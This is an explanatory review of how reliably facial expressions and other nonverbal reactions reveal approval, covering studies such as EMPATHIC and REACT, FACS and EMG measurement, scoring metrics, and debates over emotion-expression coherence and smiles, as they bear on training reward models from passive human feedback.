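# How reliably nonverbal reactions show approval or disapproval, and how this varies between people

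## Reactions as evidence of approval: terms and measures

When people watch others act, they smile, frown, nod, shake their heads or sit still. Some of these reactions, called nonverbal evaluative signals, carry information about whether the viewer approves. Psychologists have studied facial expression since Darwin. More recently, researchers in robotics and machine learning have begun to record people's reactions and use them as feedback to train robots and software agents. This is appealing because people react anyway, without stopping to fill in a rating.

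*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a software agent could learn from the faces of people watching it. A camera recorded each viewer while the agent drove a bus around a grid in a game called Robotaxi, built for the study. The agent earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Viewers knew that their own pay would rise and fall with the agent's earnings, so a viewer who half-smiled when the bus hit a parked car would be smiling at a loss of money.

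### From the crash to the reward model

Seven steps separate the crash from anything an agent could learn from it, and the signal can weaken or change at each step.

1. The event. The bus hits the car. The viewer may have looked away at that moment, or may be reacting to a noise in the corridor.
2. The private evaluation. The viewer forms a view of the crash: stupid, funny, or about what one expects from a bus that has already crashed four times. Nobody else can observe this directly. Researchers either ask the viewer or, like Cui and colleagues, set up incentives and assume that the evaluation follows the money.
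3. The expression. Coherence is how closely a person's expression follows what that person feels, and expressivity is how much the face and body move in response to events. Company matters as well. An audience effect is a change in expression caused by the real or imagined presence of other people, and a display rule is a social norm about which feelings a person may show, to whom and how strongly. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *From seeing to showing*, also describe suppression, in which people deliberately hold back an expression after the feeling has begun.
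4. The recording. A hand covers the mouth, or the head turns. Some facial movements last less than half a second, and a vision system trained on exaggerated, acted faces can miss them.
5. The reading. A person or a program interprets the movement. A smile can go with satisfaction, amusement or frustration, so even a perfect recording leaves room for error. Software may also pass over weak expressions: *Multimodal Biometric Framework for Evaluating Emotional Impact of Chromatic Manipulation* warns of a "neutral bias", a tendency to class a faint or ambiguous expression as no expression at all.
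6. The approval label. Someone turns the reading into a number and attaches it to a piece of behaviour. People react after a variable delay, and sometimes before an event that they see coming, so a label meant for the crash can end up on the harmless turn that followed it. Errors of either kind, in the number or in its placement, are label noise.
7. The reward model. Developers train a model on the labels to predict how much people approve of a behaviour or output. If the half-smile went in as approval, the model shifts slightly towards predicting that people like crashes.

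Some of these failures only leave the developer with less data, as when a still face yields no label. It is worse when a polite smile is mistaken for approval and yields a wrong label, particularly if the same mistake recurs every time the agent crashes. Improving a later step in the chain cannot recover information lost at an earlier one, so a better camera will not help if the feeling never showed on the face.

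A person's readability is how accurately others can infer that person's evaluations from their reactions. A human or machine reader's decoding accuracy is how well the reader's inferences match the person's actual evaluations. An expressive person is not necessarily readable. For example, someone who smiles at everything reveals little about what they approve of.

### Valence, approval and preference

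Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, while approval is a judgment about the agent's behaviour. They often match, but a viewer can enjoy a slapstick crash and still disapprove of the driving, and a patient can wince while fully approving of the robot drawing their blood. Preference involves comparing two options. A viewer who disapproves of every collision may still prefer that a bus hit a roadblock rather than a car.

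Researchers easily confuse valence with approval, partly because the established instruments come from research on valence. *Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues, 2020) treats the electrical activity of facial muscles as the gold standard for measuring valence. Evidence that facial reactions track valence supports a claim about approval only if pleasure and approval rose and fell together in that setting. Some studies allow a check on this. In *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection* (Nascimben and Ramsøy, 2020), people watched music videos and rated the emotional tone of each one separately from how much they liked it. Separate ratings can show that a person loved a sad song, which a single "positive or negative" scale would hide.

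*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes absolute feedback, which concerns one behaviour at a time, from relative feedback, which compares several. A frown at a crash is absolute feedback. To infer a preference from frowns, a researcher has to compare the viewer's reactions to two events and assume that equally deep frowns meant the same thing both times.

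### Passive and explicit feedback, spontaneous and posed faces

Explicit feedback is a rating, choice or button press that a person intends as an evaluation. Passive feedback consists of reactions recorded from someone who is not trying to teach or rate the system. Much of the technical literature instead uses the wider term "implicit feedback". Metz and colleagues, for example, count gestures and spoken comments as implicit, though people often intend both as messages.

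The same authors describe the practical difference in terms of a translation function, which converts a raw measurement into a piece of behaviour and a feedback value. This function is almost trivial for a button marked "good", but for a face it has to be a statistical model, with its own errors, and it also has to identify which behaviour the person was reacting to.

*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of data. In one of its two datasets, 72 people played the video game Space Invaders as teammates of a small humanoid robot called Nao and pressed keys to tell it how it was doing, while a camera recorded their faces. The key presses are explicit feedback. The facial reactions are close to passive feedback, but not purely passive, because the players knew that they were teaching. Cui and colleagues came closer to purely passive feedback by telling their viewers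 only that the researchers were recording their reactions for research. Some earlier experimenters had asked people to teach an agent with their faces, and a smile made on request for that purpose is explicit feedback.

Expressions can also be spontaneous or posed. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) defines spontaneous expressions as involuntary displays that an experimenter evokes, for example with a film or an unpleasant smell, without telling people what to show. People produce posed expressions on instruction. Spontaneous expressions are less stereotyped and more ambiguous, so a program that recognizes actors' posed expressions well may struggle with ordinary viewers. The boundary between spontaneous and posed expressions is not sharp in daily life, and it differs from the boundary between passive and explicit feedback.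 For example, a viewer who does not intend to give a rating may still put on a smile for the experimenter.

### Measuring a face

The standard vocabulary for facial movement is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible movement into numbered action units, each tied to a muscle or group of muscles. In AU12 the lip corners rise, in AU6 the cheeks rise, and in AU4 the brows lower. FACS only describes movement, so a coder who sees a half-smile records a weak AU12 and nothing about amusement or approval.

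Human coders need about 100 hours of training for certification and can take up to two hours to code one minute of video, according to *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader and FACS scoring*. Researchers with hours of footage therefore use automated trackers, and the OpenFace family is among the most widely used. Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) describe the current version in *OpenFace 3.0*. It finds and aligns the face in each video frame and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then combines the landmark positions with a broader numerical description of the face to estimate which action units are active, where each eye is looking and which of eight emotion categories, including "neutral", fits best. It does not estimate approval, so anyone who wants that measure has to train a further model on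 the tracker's outputs, as Cui and colleagues did with action units and head movements from the earlier OpenFace 2.0.

Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the electrical activity of contracting muscles, including contractions too small to see. Researchers mostly record the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the lip corners in a smile, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows down in a frown. The method is very sensitive, but it confines the work to the laboratory, and people tolerate only a few electrodes at a time. *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG* notes that the corrugator also becomes active under mental load, so a viewer who is concentrating can produce the same trace as one who disapproves.

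### What a reward model does with the labels

The reader and the reward model are easy to confuse. The reader estimates approval from a face, while the reward model takes in a behaviour, such as a route through the grid or an answer from a chatbot, and returns a score that predicts how much people would approve of it. Once developers have trained the reward model, they no longer need the face and use the model's scores as the target when they train the agent. Because these scores only approximate what people want, the agent will also optimize for any errors in them.

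The most common design learns from pairs. A person says which of two outputs is better, and the model gives each output *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the model's probability that the person prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. Training adjusts the scores so that the outputs people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Passive reactions do not come in pairs, so researchers must either build pairs from them or train a model that predicts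 a value for each event separately.

### Scoring a reader

Four measures recur in research on reactions.

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together in a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. If a viewer's smiles widen in exact proportion to the viewer's ratings, *r* is 1. At *r* = .30, smiles account for only 9% of the variation in ratings, because the share is *r* squared. A correlation within one viewer, which shows whether that viewer smiles more at the moments they like, is different from a correlation across viewers, which shows whether the viewers who smile most also like the agent most.

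A hit rate is the share of cases in which the reader gives the right answer, and it is meaningful only when compared with the rate expected from guessing. A reader who identifies the viewer's preferred clip 60% of the time is 10 percentage points above chance when choosing between two clips, and 50 points above chance when choosing among ten.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. In Robotaxi the correct order is passenger, roadblock, parked car. Someone who swaps the last two gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of .33. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guesses average 0. With only three items, a guesser scores .33 or better half the time, so a single such result barely distinguishes skill from chance, and researchers need averages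 over many viewers.

Researchers use the F1 score for action units because it suits rare events. In a hypothetical example, a viewer watches 1,000 moves by an agent and disapproves of 100, and a program reports disapproval whenever it detects a frown.

| | Viewer disapproved | Viewer did not disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Program reports disapproval | 60 | 90 |
| Program reports nothing | 40 | 810 |

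The program is right 870 times, an accuracy of 87%. A program that never reported disapproval would be right 900 times and would be useless. Accuracy is misleading here because the base rate, the share of moves the viewer disapproved of, is only 10%. F1 leaves out the 810 easy cases, in which the program correctly reported no disapproval. It combines precision (60 of the 150 reports were correct, or 40%) with recall (the program caught 60 of the 100 disapproved moves, or 60%). F1 is twice the number of correct reports, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Here that is 120 / (120 + 90 + 40), or .48, whereas the program that never reported disapproval would score 0.

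In the table, the viewer frowned at 60% of the moves they disapproved of, but only 40% of their frowns meant disapproval. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call inferring a feeling from a face a reverse inference. Its success depends on the base rate of the feeling as well as on the face. If the agent got worse and the viewer disapproved of 500 moves in 1,000, but still frowned at the same share of disapproved moves and of other moves, 86% of frowns (300 of 350) would mean disapproval. Barrett and colleagues also point to the base rate of the expression itself, since a person who scowls throughout an experiment will appear to scowl reliably when angry.

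F1 still depends partly on the base rate. The same program scores higher in the second scenario, at .71, but a program that reported disapproval at every move would also score higher there, at .67 compared with .18 in the first. F1 scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. Some researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of .50 whatever the base rate.

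All of these measures compare a reading with a correct answer, but for approval that answer is itself an estimate. It may come from a rating given afterwards, a key press or, in Robotaxi, the points. If a Robotaxi viewer found the crash funny and did not care about the money, a reader who judged this correctly would still be marked wrong.

### Familiar people and new people

A face-reading program's score also depends on whose faces its developers set aside for the test. A familiar-person test uses new recordings of people who were in the training data, while a new-person test uses recordings of people the program has never processed.

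*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains the difference with four imaginary people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, so speed does not separate the groups. But if the program has been trained on nine of a person's ten recordings, it can match the tenth to the same speed and repeat the diagnosis. It scores 100% because it has learned to recognise individuals. When each person is left out of training in turn, accuracy falls to roughly 50%, which is chance.

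A program that reads faces can take the same shortcut. If one viewer with heavy brows happened to dislike most of what the agent did, the program can learn that heavy brows mean disapproval and still score well on a familiar-person test. Video makes this worse because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the same moment in both the training and test sets. Even without this shortcut, new people are harder to read because their resting faces, range of movement and habits differ from those in the training data. Adjusting for these differences in each person is called calibration. A familiar-person test can be the right one for a calibrated system, provided that the test recordings come from a later session. A household robot may have months to calibrate to its owner, but a robot in a shop has to read each customer without earlier recordings.

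## How often a felt evaluation shows on the face

A viewer who dislikes what an agent has just done may frown or may sit still. The rate of visible reaction is the share of felt evaluations that produce any movement an observer could see. Coherence is how closely the movement matches the feeling. Psychologists have measured both, but mostly for emotions such as amusement and disgust rather than for approval.

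### Why anyone expects feelings to show

Nikolic and colleagues (2026) describe a functional view in which the bodily changes of emotion first helped animals respond to events. These changes later became useful for communication, because observers could infer a feeling from an outward sign consistently linked to it. Supporters of the basic-emotion approach, which Ekman did most to develop, make the more specific claim that each of a few emotions has a prototype, a typical set of facial movements. For anger, these are furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Supporters accept that people add or drop a movement, but they attribute larger departures, such as an angry person's still face, to separate processes like display rules or deliberate suppression.

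Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that a face shows an emotion reliably enough to diagnose it. They concluded that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they also found that the same emotion often produces different facial movements or none, that the same movement accompanies different states, and that the links between emotions and movements generalize only to a limited extent across contexts and cultures. They also describe a rival account, in which this variation is a normal part of expressing emotion. On that account, someone angry at an obstacle may get further by scowling, laughing or keeping a still face, depending on who is present, so a still face is not unusual.

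*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) points out that several face-reading programs are built on the common view that facial expressions match feelings, although psychologists still disagree about whether they do.

### The dispute over the meta-analyses

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three meta-analyses (statistical combinations of many studies' results) covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first included only studies that had used FACS to look for the full predicted expression. Emotion and expression co-occurred at an average of .13, which is about one case in eight if read as a proportion. The second also counted partial expressions and accepted other coding systems, and the average rose to .23. In the third, the correlation between how strongly people reported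 feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression averaged .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied considerably between samples, so faces were much more or much less informative in some settings than the averages indicate. The authors concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted signals.

Individual emotions can show on the face much more often than the average. According to *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an article republished by Pocket, meta-analyses show that angry people in urban cultures scowl or partly scowl about 35% of the time.

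Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analyses. They calculated that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies of amusement out of their main analyses of happiness, along with within-person designs, in which researchers follow the same person across many moments. They argued that including those studies would have made the effects even larger.

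The disagreement over size is mostly about the word "reliably". Witkower and colleagues call an association reliable if it is clearly present and replicates. Durán and Fernández-Dols call it reliable if the emotion can be counted on to produce the expression. A correlation of .30 meets the first definition but not the second. If feeling and expression both follow a bell curve and *r* = .30, then in a random pair of viewers, the one who felt more will also show the stronger expression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That difference is clear across thousands of viewers but almost useless for judging which of two people felt more.

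An expression that rarely accompanies an emotion can still be informative when it appears, since that also depends on how often other people make the same face. Imagine an audience in which half the viewers are disgusted, and 13% of the disgusted viewers and 1% of the others show the full expression of disgust. In this hypothetical audience, 93% of those making the face are disgusted, but an observer relying on it would miss 87% of the disgusted viewers. If 10% of the others made the face too, the observer would miss just as many, and only 57% of those making it would be disgusted.

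### Amusement and everything else

Figures for each emotion make the objection about exclusions easier to judge. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) collects them from laboratory experiments, mostly with adults, and separates amusement from other kinds of happiness. The middle column below gives the share of people who showed the predicted expression or some part of it.

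| Feeling | People who visibly reacted | Average correlation within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at a joke, 61% when tickled, 90% at an unexpected funny event, 100% at a clowning experimenter | .56 to .73 |
| Other pleasant feelings | not reported | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | mostly under 40%, at most 53% | .46 |
| Disgust | 11% to 37% | .20 to .35 from video, .04 from EMG |
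| Sadness | not reported | .24 from EMG, .74 from observers' ratings |
| Anger | 4% | .19 |
| Fear | 6% to 33% | .06 to .11 |

The evidence for some of these numbers is weak. The 4% for anger comes from schoolchildren who lost a game and a prize to a cheat, and the correlations for anger and fear come from people who imagined a scene while electrodes recorded their brow activity. Some of the disgust figures are probably too high, because the experimenters showed several revolting things and counted anyone who reacted to at least one. Researchers recorded "disgust" in 67% to 79% of viewers of one surgery film, but they counted a lowered brow as disgust, which is unusual.

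Full expressions are rarer still. In most studies of surprise, few or no participants combined raised brows, widened eyes and an open mouth, and the highest rate was 7.6%. When people in one experiment left the laboratory through the door they had entered by and found themselves in an unfamiliar room, each component of surprise appeared in only 21% to 33% of them. Amused people also seldom produced the textbook smile. After hearing a joke, 57% of listeners raised their lip corners, but only 23% raised their cheeks as well.

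Witkower and colleagues therefore have a point about amusement. Basic-emotion theorists count it as a form of happiness, and their prediction does better for amusement than for any other emotion. But including it would barely improve the results for the other five emotions. Within-person designs would not help much either, because most within-person correlations for emotions other than amusement are modest. Reisenzein and colleagues quote the humour researcher Willibald Ruch, who wrote that coefficients between .30 and .40 "do not suggest a coherent response pattern".

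Amusement is a special case, so a face reader that detects it well may not detect approval as well. A developer who tests a face reader on comedy clips will get encouraging results, and may then use it on people reading a chatbot's summary of a tenancy agreement. Any satisfaction they get from a clear summary is more like the second row of the table than the first.

### Weak feelings and hidden feelings

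Basic-emotion theorists mainly explain still faces by saying that the feeling was too weak to move the muscles or that the person held the expression back. Both explanations must be right some of the time, but Reisenzein and colleagues argue that neither accounts for the general pattern.

They give four reasons to doubt that weak feelings explain the missing reactions. First, experimenters have used fairly strong provocations for each emotion. Second, EMG should detect the missing reactions to weak feelings, yet correlations based on it are usually lower than those based on visible movement. Third, moderate amusement is enough to produce high coherence. Fourth, in direct tests, coherence rose with the strength of the feeling for amusement but not for surprise or sadness. These tests also count against the idea that every emotion except amusement has a very high threshold for showing.

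Except for amusement, coherence between feelings and facial expressions has usually been low even when people were alone, so holding back in front of others is unlikely to be the full explanation. Studies with hidden cameras give stronger evidence, because viewers who don't know they are being filmed have little reason to compose their faces. Fernández-Dols, Sánchez and colleagues (1997), in *Are Spontaneous Expressions and Emotions Linked*, secretly filmed people watching a film chosen to arouse intense emotions and found no coherence between their faces and their reports. Of the 22 who named disgust as their main reaction to one horror scene, eight wrinkled their noses and none raised the upper lip, the other movement the theory predicts.

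Reisenzein and colleagues consider a third possibility, that a felt emotion shows on the face only when some further condition is met. Researchers have looked for such a condition only for surprise. They have ruled out several candidates, including the novelty of the event and its relevance to the person's goals, but have not found one that explains when surprise shows.

### Following one viewer from moment to moment

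Comparing different viewers mixes up how much each person felt with how expressive they are. Within-person correlations avoid this, and Reisenzein and colleagues regard them as the most informative available measure. They are also closer to the task of a system that watches one user for an hour to work out which moments that user liked.

The best-known results come from a study published in 2005 by the psychologist Iris Mauss and colleagues. Participants continuously rated their own feelings as they watched film scenes, and observers separately rated the participants' faces in the same way. The researchers then correlated the two series of ratings for each participant. The average correlation was .73 for amusement and .74 for sadness, and it was .68 in a second study of amusement in 2011. On the bell-curve assumption used above, a correlation of about .7 means that, for any two moments, the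 viewer smiles more at the one they found funnier roughly three times in four.

The figure for sadness needs more caution than the one for amusement. The sad clip showed a woman crying, so some viewers may have been copying her face instead of expressing their own sadness. The observers also judged sadness by eye instead of coding movements, and a bowed head may have influenced them. Other researchers measured the brow muscle while people imagined sad scenes and found an average within-person correlation of only .24. The results for amusement have much broader support. In earlier experiments with jokes and cartoons, within-person correlations between rated funniness and smiling or laughter ranged from .56 to .71, whether researchers used observers, FACS or electrodes.

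Some feelings don't show on the face even when each person is compared only with themselves. The average within-person correlation between feeling and expression was .46 for surprise. In three studies where people looked at disgusting pictures or real objects, including live mealworms and a dead cockroach, the average correlations from video were between .20 and .35. Even if a system has learned how its user reacts, there will be long stretches when the user's opinion changes but their face hardly does.

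### Valence in the brow and the cheek

Judging approval may only require telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, not anger from disgust, and the evidence for this simpler distinction is somewhat better. *Crosstalk in Facial EMG and Its Reduction Using ICA* (2023) summarizes a large body of EMG research in which the frowning muscle (corrugator) becomes more active as people rate their experience as less pleasant, and the smiling muscle (zygomaticus) becomes more active as they rate it as more pleasant. In one of the experiments it cites, the activity of both muscles tracked viewers' continuous ratings during emotional films.

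Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity*, recorded the brow and smile muscles of 68 women who looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read single words. The women rated their positive and negative reactions separately. Pleasantness had a stronger linear effect on the brow muscle than on the smile muscle, but the difference was small. From the published plots, Reisenzein and colleagues estimated the average within-person correlations between pleasantness and muscle activity. Ignoring the sign, they were about .35 for the brow muscle and .30 for the smile muscle with pictures, .25 and .20 with sounds, and .10 for both with words.

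The separate ratings help to explain the difference. Negative feelings increased activity over the brow muscle and positive feelings reduced it, so that the muscle responded along the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. The smile muscle showed no such opposition. In simplified form:

brow activity = resting level + *a* × negative feeling − *b* × positive feeling

smile activity = resting level + *c* × positive feeling

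As a viewer goes from neutral to disgusted, activity in the brow muscle rises, while activity in the smile muscle hardly changes. One likely reason is that the brow muscle keeps some tension at rest and can relax below that level, whereas a resting smile muscle is already nearly slack. People also have finer deliberate control over the mouth, which they need for talking, and this may make its movements a less direct response to feeling. Larsen and colleagues had expected the brow to show feeling more reliably because of what physiologists knew about the nerve supply of the face.

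The smile muscle's response may not be flat even in the unpleasant half of the scale. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* (2022) reports a V-shaped relation, in which activity in the smile muscle and the muscle around the eye rose towards both ends of the pleasantness scale. Brow muscle activity again fell in a straight line as pleasantness increased. Where the relation is V-shaped, strong cheek activity could come from a delighted or a revolted viewer, and brow activity is needed to tell them apart.

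The brow's advantage does not appear in every experiment. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition* (2013), people watched moving faces, and felt pleasantness correlated about as strongly with activity in the brow (−.26) as in the smile muscle (.28). Imitation probably contributed to both correlations, since the viewers were looking at smiles and frowns. *Optomyography-based sensing of facial expression derived arousal and valence* (2023) measured adults with depression using optical sensors. Brow activity separated clips they rated as negative from neutral ones fairly well (effect sizes of .38 and .39 for the two sides of the face), but barely separated positive clips from neutral ones (.07).

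A lowered brow is also the least specific of the unpleasant expressions. Reisenzein and colleagues note that it is the facial movement people show most often in sadness, anger and fear, and the most common reaction to disgusting objects. They add that some surprising events produce it too, and suggest that it may accompany something these states share, such as displeasure, a blocked goal or mental effort.

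### Reactions to films and to passing robots

Laboratory stimuli are chosen to provoke reactions. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017) had Japanese students watch four short films alone while the computer's built-in camera secretly filmed them. The films were meant to arouse amusement, disgust, sadness and surprise. The researchers told the students about the recording afterwards and deleted the footage of the one who objected, which left 116 recordings of 29 people. Two judges picked the frame from each recording that seemed to show the clearest reaction, and trained coders listed the action units in it.

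Even in these hand-picked frames, most of the common movements appeared in fewer than half of the recordings. The lip corners rose in 21%, the brows came down in 15% and the upper lip rose in 14%. These percentages cover all four films, including a sad one that wouldn't be expected to make people smile. There were 24 smiles in total and 29 viewings of an amusing film, so most students could have smiled at that film. The upper lip rose in 16 recordings, so it rose in at most 55% of the viewings of the disgusting film.

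When the movements did appear, some of them predicted students' emotion ratings. Students whose lip corners rose gave amusement ratings about 2 points higher on a nine-point scale, and those whose upper lips rose gave disgust ratings about 4 points higher, with the other movements in the model held constant. The lowered brow predicted none of the 16 emotions they rated. With only 17 cases, that is weak evidence against the EMG results, but it suggests that a link found by averaging electrical activity over many trials can be hard to detect in a single video frame.

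Most events outside the laboratory are milder. For *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots*, Gankhuyag, Talay and colleagues (2024) drove a parcel robot along a busy path on an Austrian university campus at lunchtime and noted how 799 pedestrians reacted. They counted a smile as positive, signs of discomfort as negative and any other expression as neutral. Most pedestrians (80%) either reacted neutrally (432) or showed no noticeable reaction (210), while 153 smiled and 4 looked uncomfortable.

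Inattention explains only part of this. The observers recorded 588 people making eye contact with the robot, and at most 26% of them smiled. The robot's appearance mattered too. It had a printed cartoon face, happy or angry, for 399 of the pedestrians and no face for the other 400. The odds of a smile were about 72% lower with no face than with the happy face.

Nobody asked the pedestrians what they thought of the robot. Some of the 80% will have had no opinion, and others will have had one that did not show. The study therefore measures how often an encounter produced a visible reaction. Among pedestrians who had an opinion, the rate could be considerably higher. A developer who collects passive feedback has the same problem. Most of the recorded faces will show no clear reaction, and the developer cannot tell from the recording alone whether those people were indifferent or felt approval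 or dislike without showing it.

### Whether liking or disliking shows more

On the campus path, smiles outnumbered signs of discomfort by 38 to 1. The pedestrians may have had little to dislike, so this ratio doesn't establish that people show liking more readily than disliking. A fair comparison requires experiments in which the researchers know that people had a bad experience.

In a 1996 experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues describe, children aged 5 to 12 sniffed fishy and faecal odours, and at most 37% wrinkled their noses or raised their upper lips. Adults watching a film of workshop accidents reacted at the same rate. Disliking looks less visible than liking if these results are compared with the 57% of people who smile at a joke, but the comparison changes if the pleasant experience isn't funny. In meta-analyses by Durán and Fernández-Dols, disgust ranked highest of the six emotions,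 above happiness, from which they had excluded amusement. Larsen and colleagues found that the frowning muscle responded slightly more to pleasantness than the smiling muscle did.

Whether a feeling shows on the face seems to depend more on the specific emotion than on whether it is positive or negative. People usually show amusement, but they show disgust perhaps a third of the time. Quiet pleasure is only weakly linked to facial expression, and so is irritation, judging by the cheated schoolchildren. In Nascimben and Ramsøy's music-video experiment, smile-muscle activity followed viewers' ratings of emotional tone more closely than their ratings of liking.

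Irritation is probably the most common form of disapproval that a clumsy agent provokes, and it seldom shows on the face, so the lack of a frown is weak evidence that the viewer doesn't mind. Suppose a viewer dislikes half of an agent's moves, and frowns at 37% of those and 5% of the others. A frown then means dislike 88% of the time, and a still face lowers the probability of dislike from 50% to 40%. If the viewer frowns at only 4% of the disliked moves and 1% of the others, a frown still means dislike 80% of the time, but the viewer rarely frowns, and a still face lowers the probability only to 49%.

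## Why the same expression can mean approval, disapproval or neither

A viewer's reaction still needs interpreting, because every common movement of the face or head has several ordinary causes, many of them unrelated to whether the viewer liked what the agent did.

### Smiles

People smile when they are pleased, but also to be polite or to smooth over an awkward moment. Rychlowska and colleagues (2017) distinguish reward smiles, which go with enjoyment, from affiliative smiles, which people use to seem approachable, to acknowledge someone or to appease them. A person who smiles at a robot that has just dropped a plate may only be excusing the mistake.

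People also smile when they are frustrated. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) told 27 graduate students that they would be testing the usability of a web form, which the researchers had rigged. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to an invented claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form rejected the date for not matching a format it had never specified, then rejected the "About Me" answer for being under 500 characters. Students who got past this met a nearly illegible CAPTCHA, and the software marked every answer wrong. It then asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people. Finally, they watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and told a funny story.

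In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience and a delightful one to an on-screen cartoon character that encouraged them to show the feeling. About 10% of them smiled while acting frustration, compared with close to 90% of the students who were really frustrated.

The employees were also retelling an old story, while the students were complaining to a camera about a form they had just failed to complete. Complaining to a camera may have called for some politeness, but the students were alone in the room, and many also smiled while silently filling in the form. Whatever the reason, the difference matters to anyone who trains software on actors. Hoque and colleagues had five standard programs sort clips into frustration, delight and neutral from face and voice. The programs averaged 82% accuracy on the acted clips and 42% on the real ones, where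 always guessing "neutral" would have scored 38%.

The researchers then compared 20 frustrated smiles from the form-filling with 14 delighted smiles from the baby video to see whether they unfold differently. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average and the delighted ones 13.8. Average intensity, on a software scale from 0 to 100, was 47 for the frustrated smiles and 76 for the delighted ones. The most useful single feature was the slope, meaning how a smile's intensity changed from beginning to end. Some people's delighted smiles built gradually to a peak, whereas some frustrated students opened their complaint with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again.

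A program that used this timing classified 92% of the smiles correctly, including all the frustrated ones. Ten people who watched the same clips without sound classified 69% correctly. They recognized 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, mistaking the rest for delight.

The 92% is probably too high. There were only 34 clips, and the researchers held out one clip at a time rather than one person, so some of the test clips showed people who also appeared in the training clips. The tasks may also explain part of the difference in timing. A smile has time to grow during a funny video, while someone filling in a form has to move on to the next box.

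### Smiles that reach the eyes

A much older proposal is to look at the eyes. In a Duchenne smile, named after a nineteenth-century French neurologist, the cheeks rise and the eyes narrow (AU6) while the lip corners go up (AU12). Ekman and colleagues argued that these smiles come from real enjoyment, and that smiles without AU6 are false or cover a negative feeling. If that were right, a camera system could filter out polite smiles by checking for AU6.

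Early evidence suggested that Duchenne smiles are a sign of positive emotion. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), people watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not.

Later experiments weakened the case that Duchenne smiles show real enjoyment. In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) recorded similar numbers of Duchenne smiles from people watching something amusing and from people told to pose a smile. Hoque and colleagues also cite a 1991 study in which preschool children showed more Duchenne smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding.

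One explanation is that the cheeks tend to rise whenever someone smiles broadly, whatever the reason. Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested this in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, using 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, improvised a song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task they rated how amused or happy they had felt. An increase of one standard deviation in cheek raising (AU6) went with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in amusement, but this fell to 0.08 when the researchers compared smiles that were equally strong at the mouth. The strength of the mouth movement was about three times as strongly associated with amusement. Among broad smiles, though, higher cheeks still went with somewhat more amusement.

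*"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* (Spice, 2021) reports a simpler comparison from the same group. Duchenne smiles made up 90% of the smiles from people who reported positive emotion and 80% of those from people who reported none. Crinkled eyes (AU6) are therefore weak evidence of positive emotion. Their absence is more informative, since smiles without AU6 were twice as common among people who reported no positive emotion (20% against 10%). Human judges nevertheless credited volunteers whose eyes crinkled with more positive emotion.

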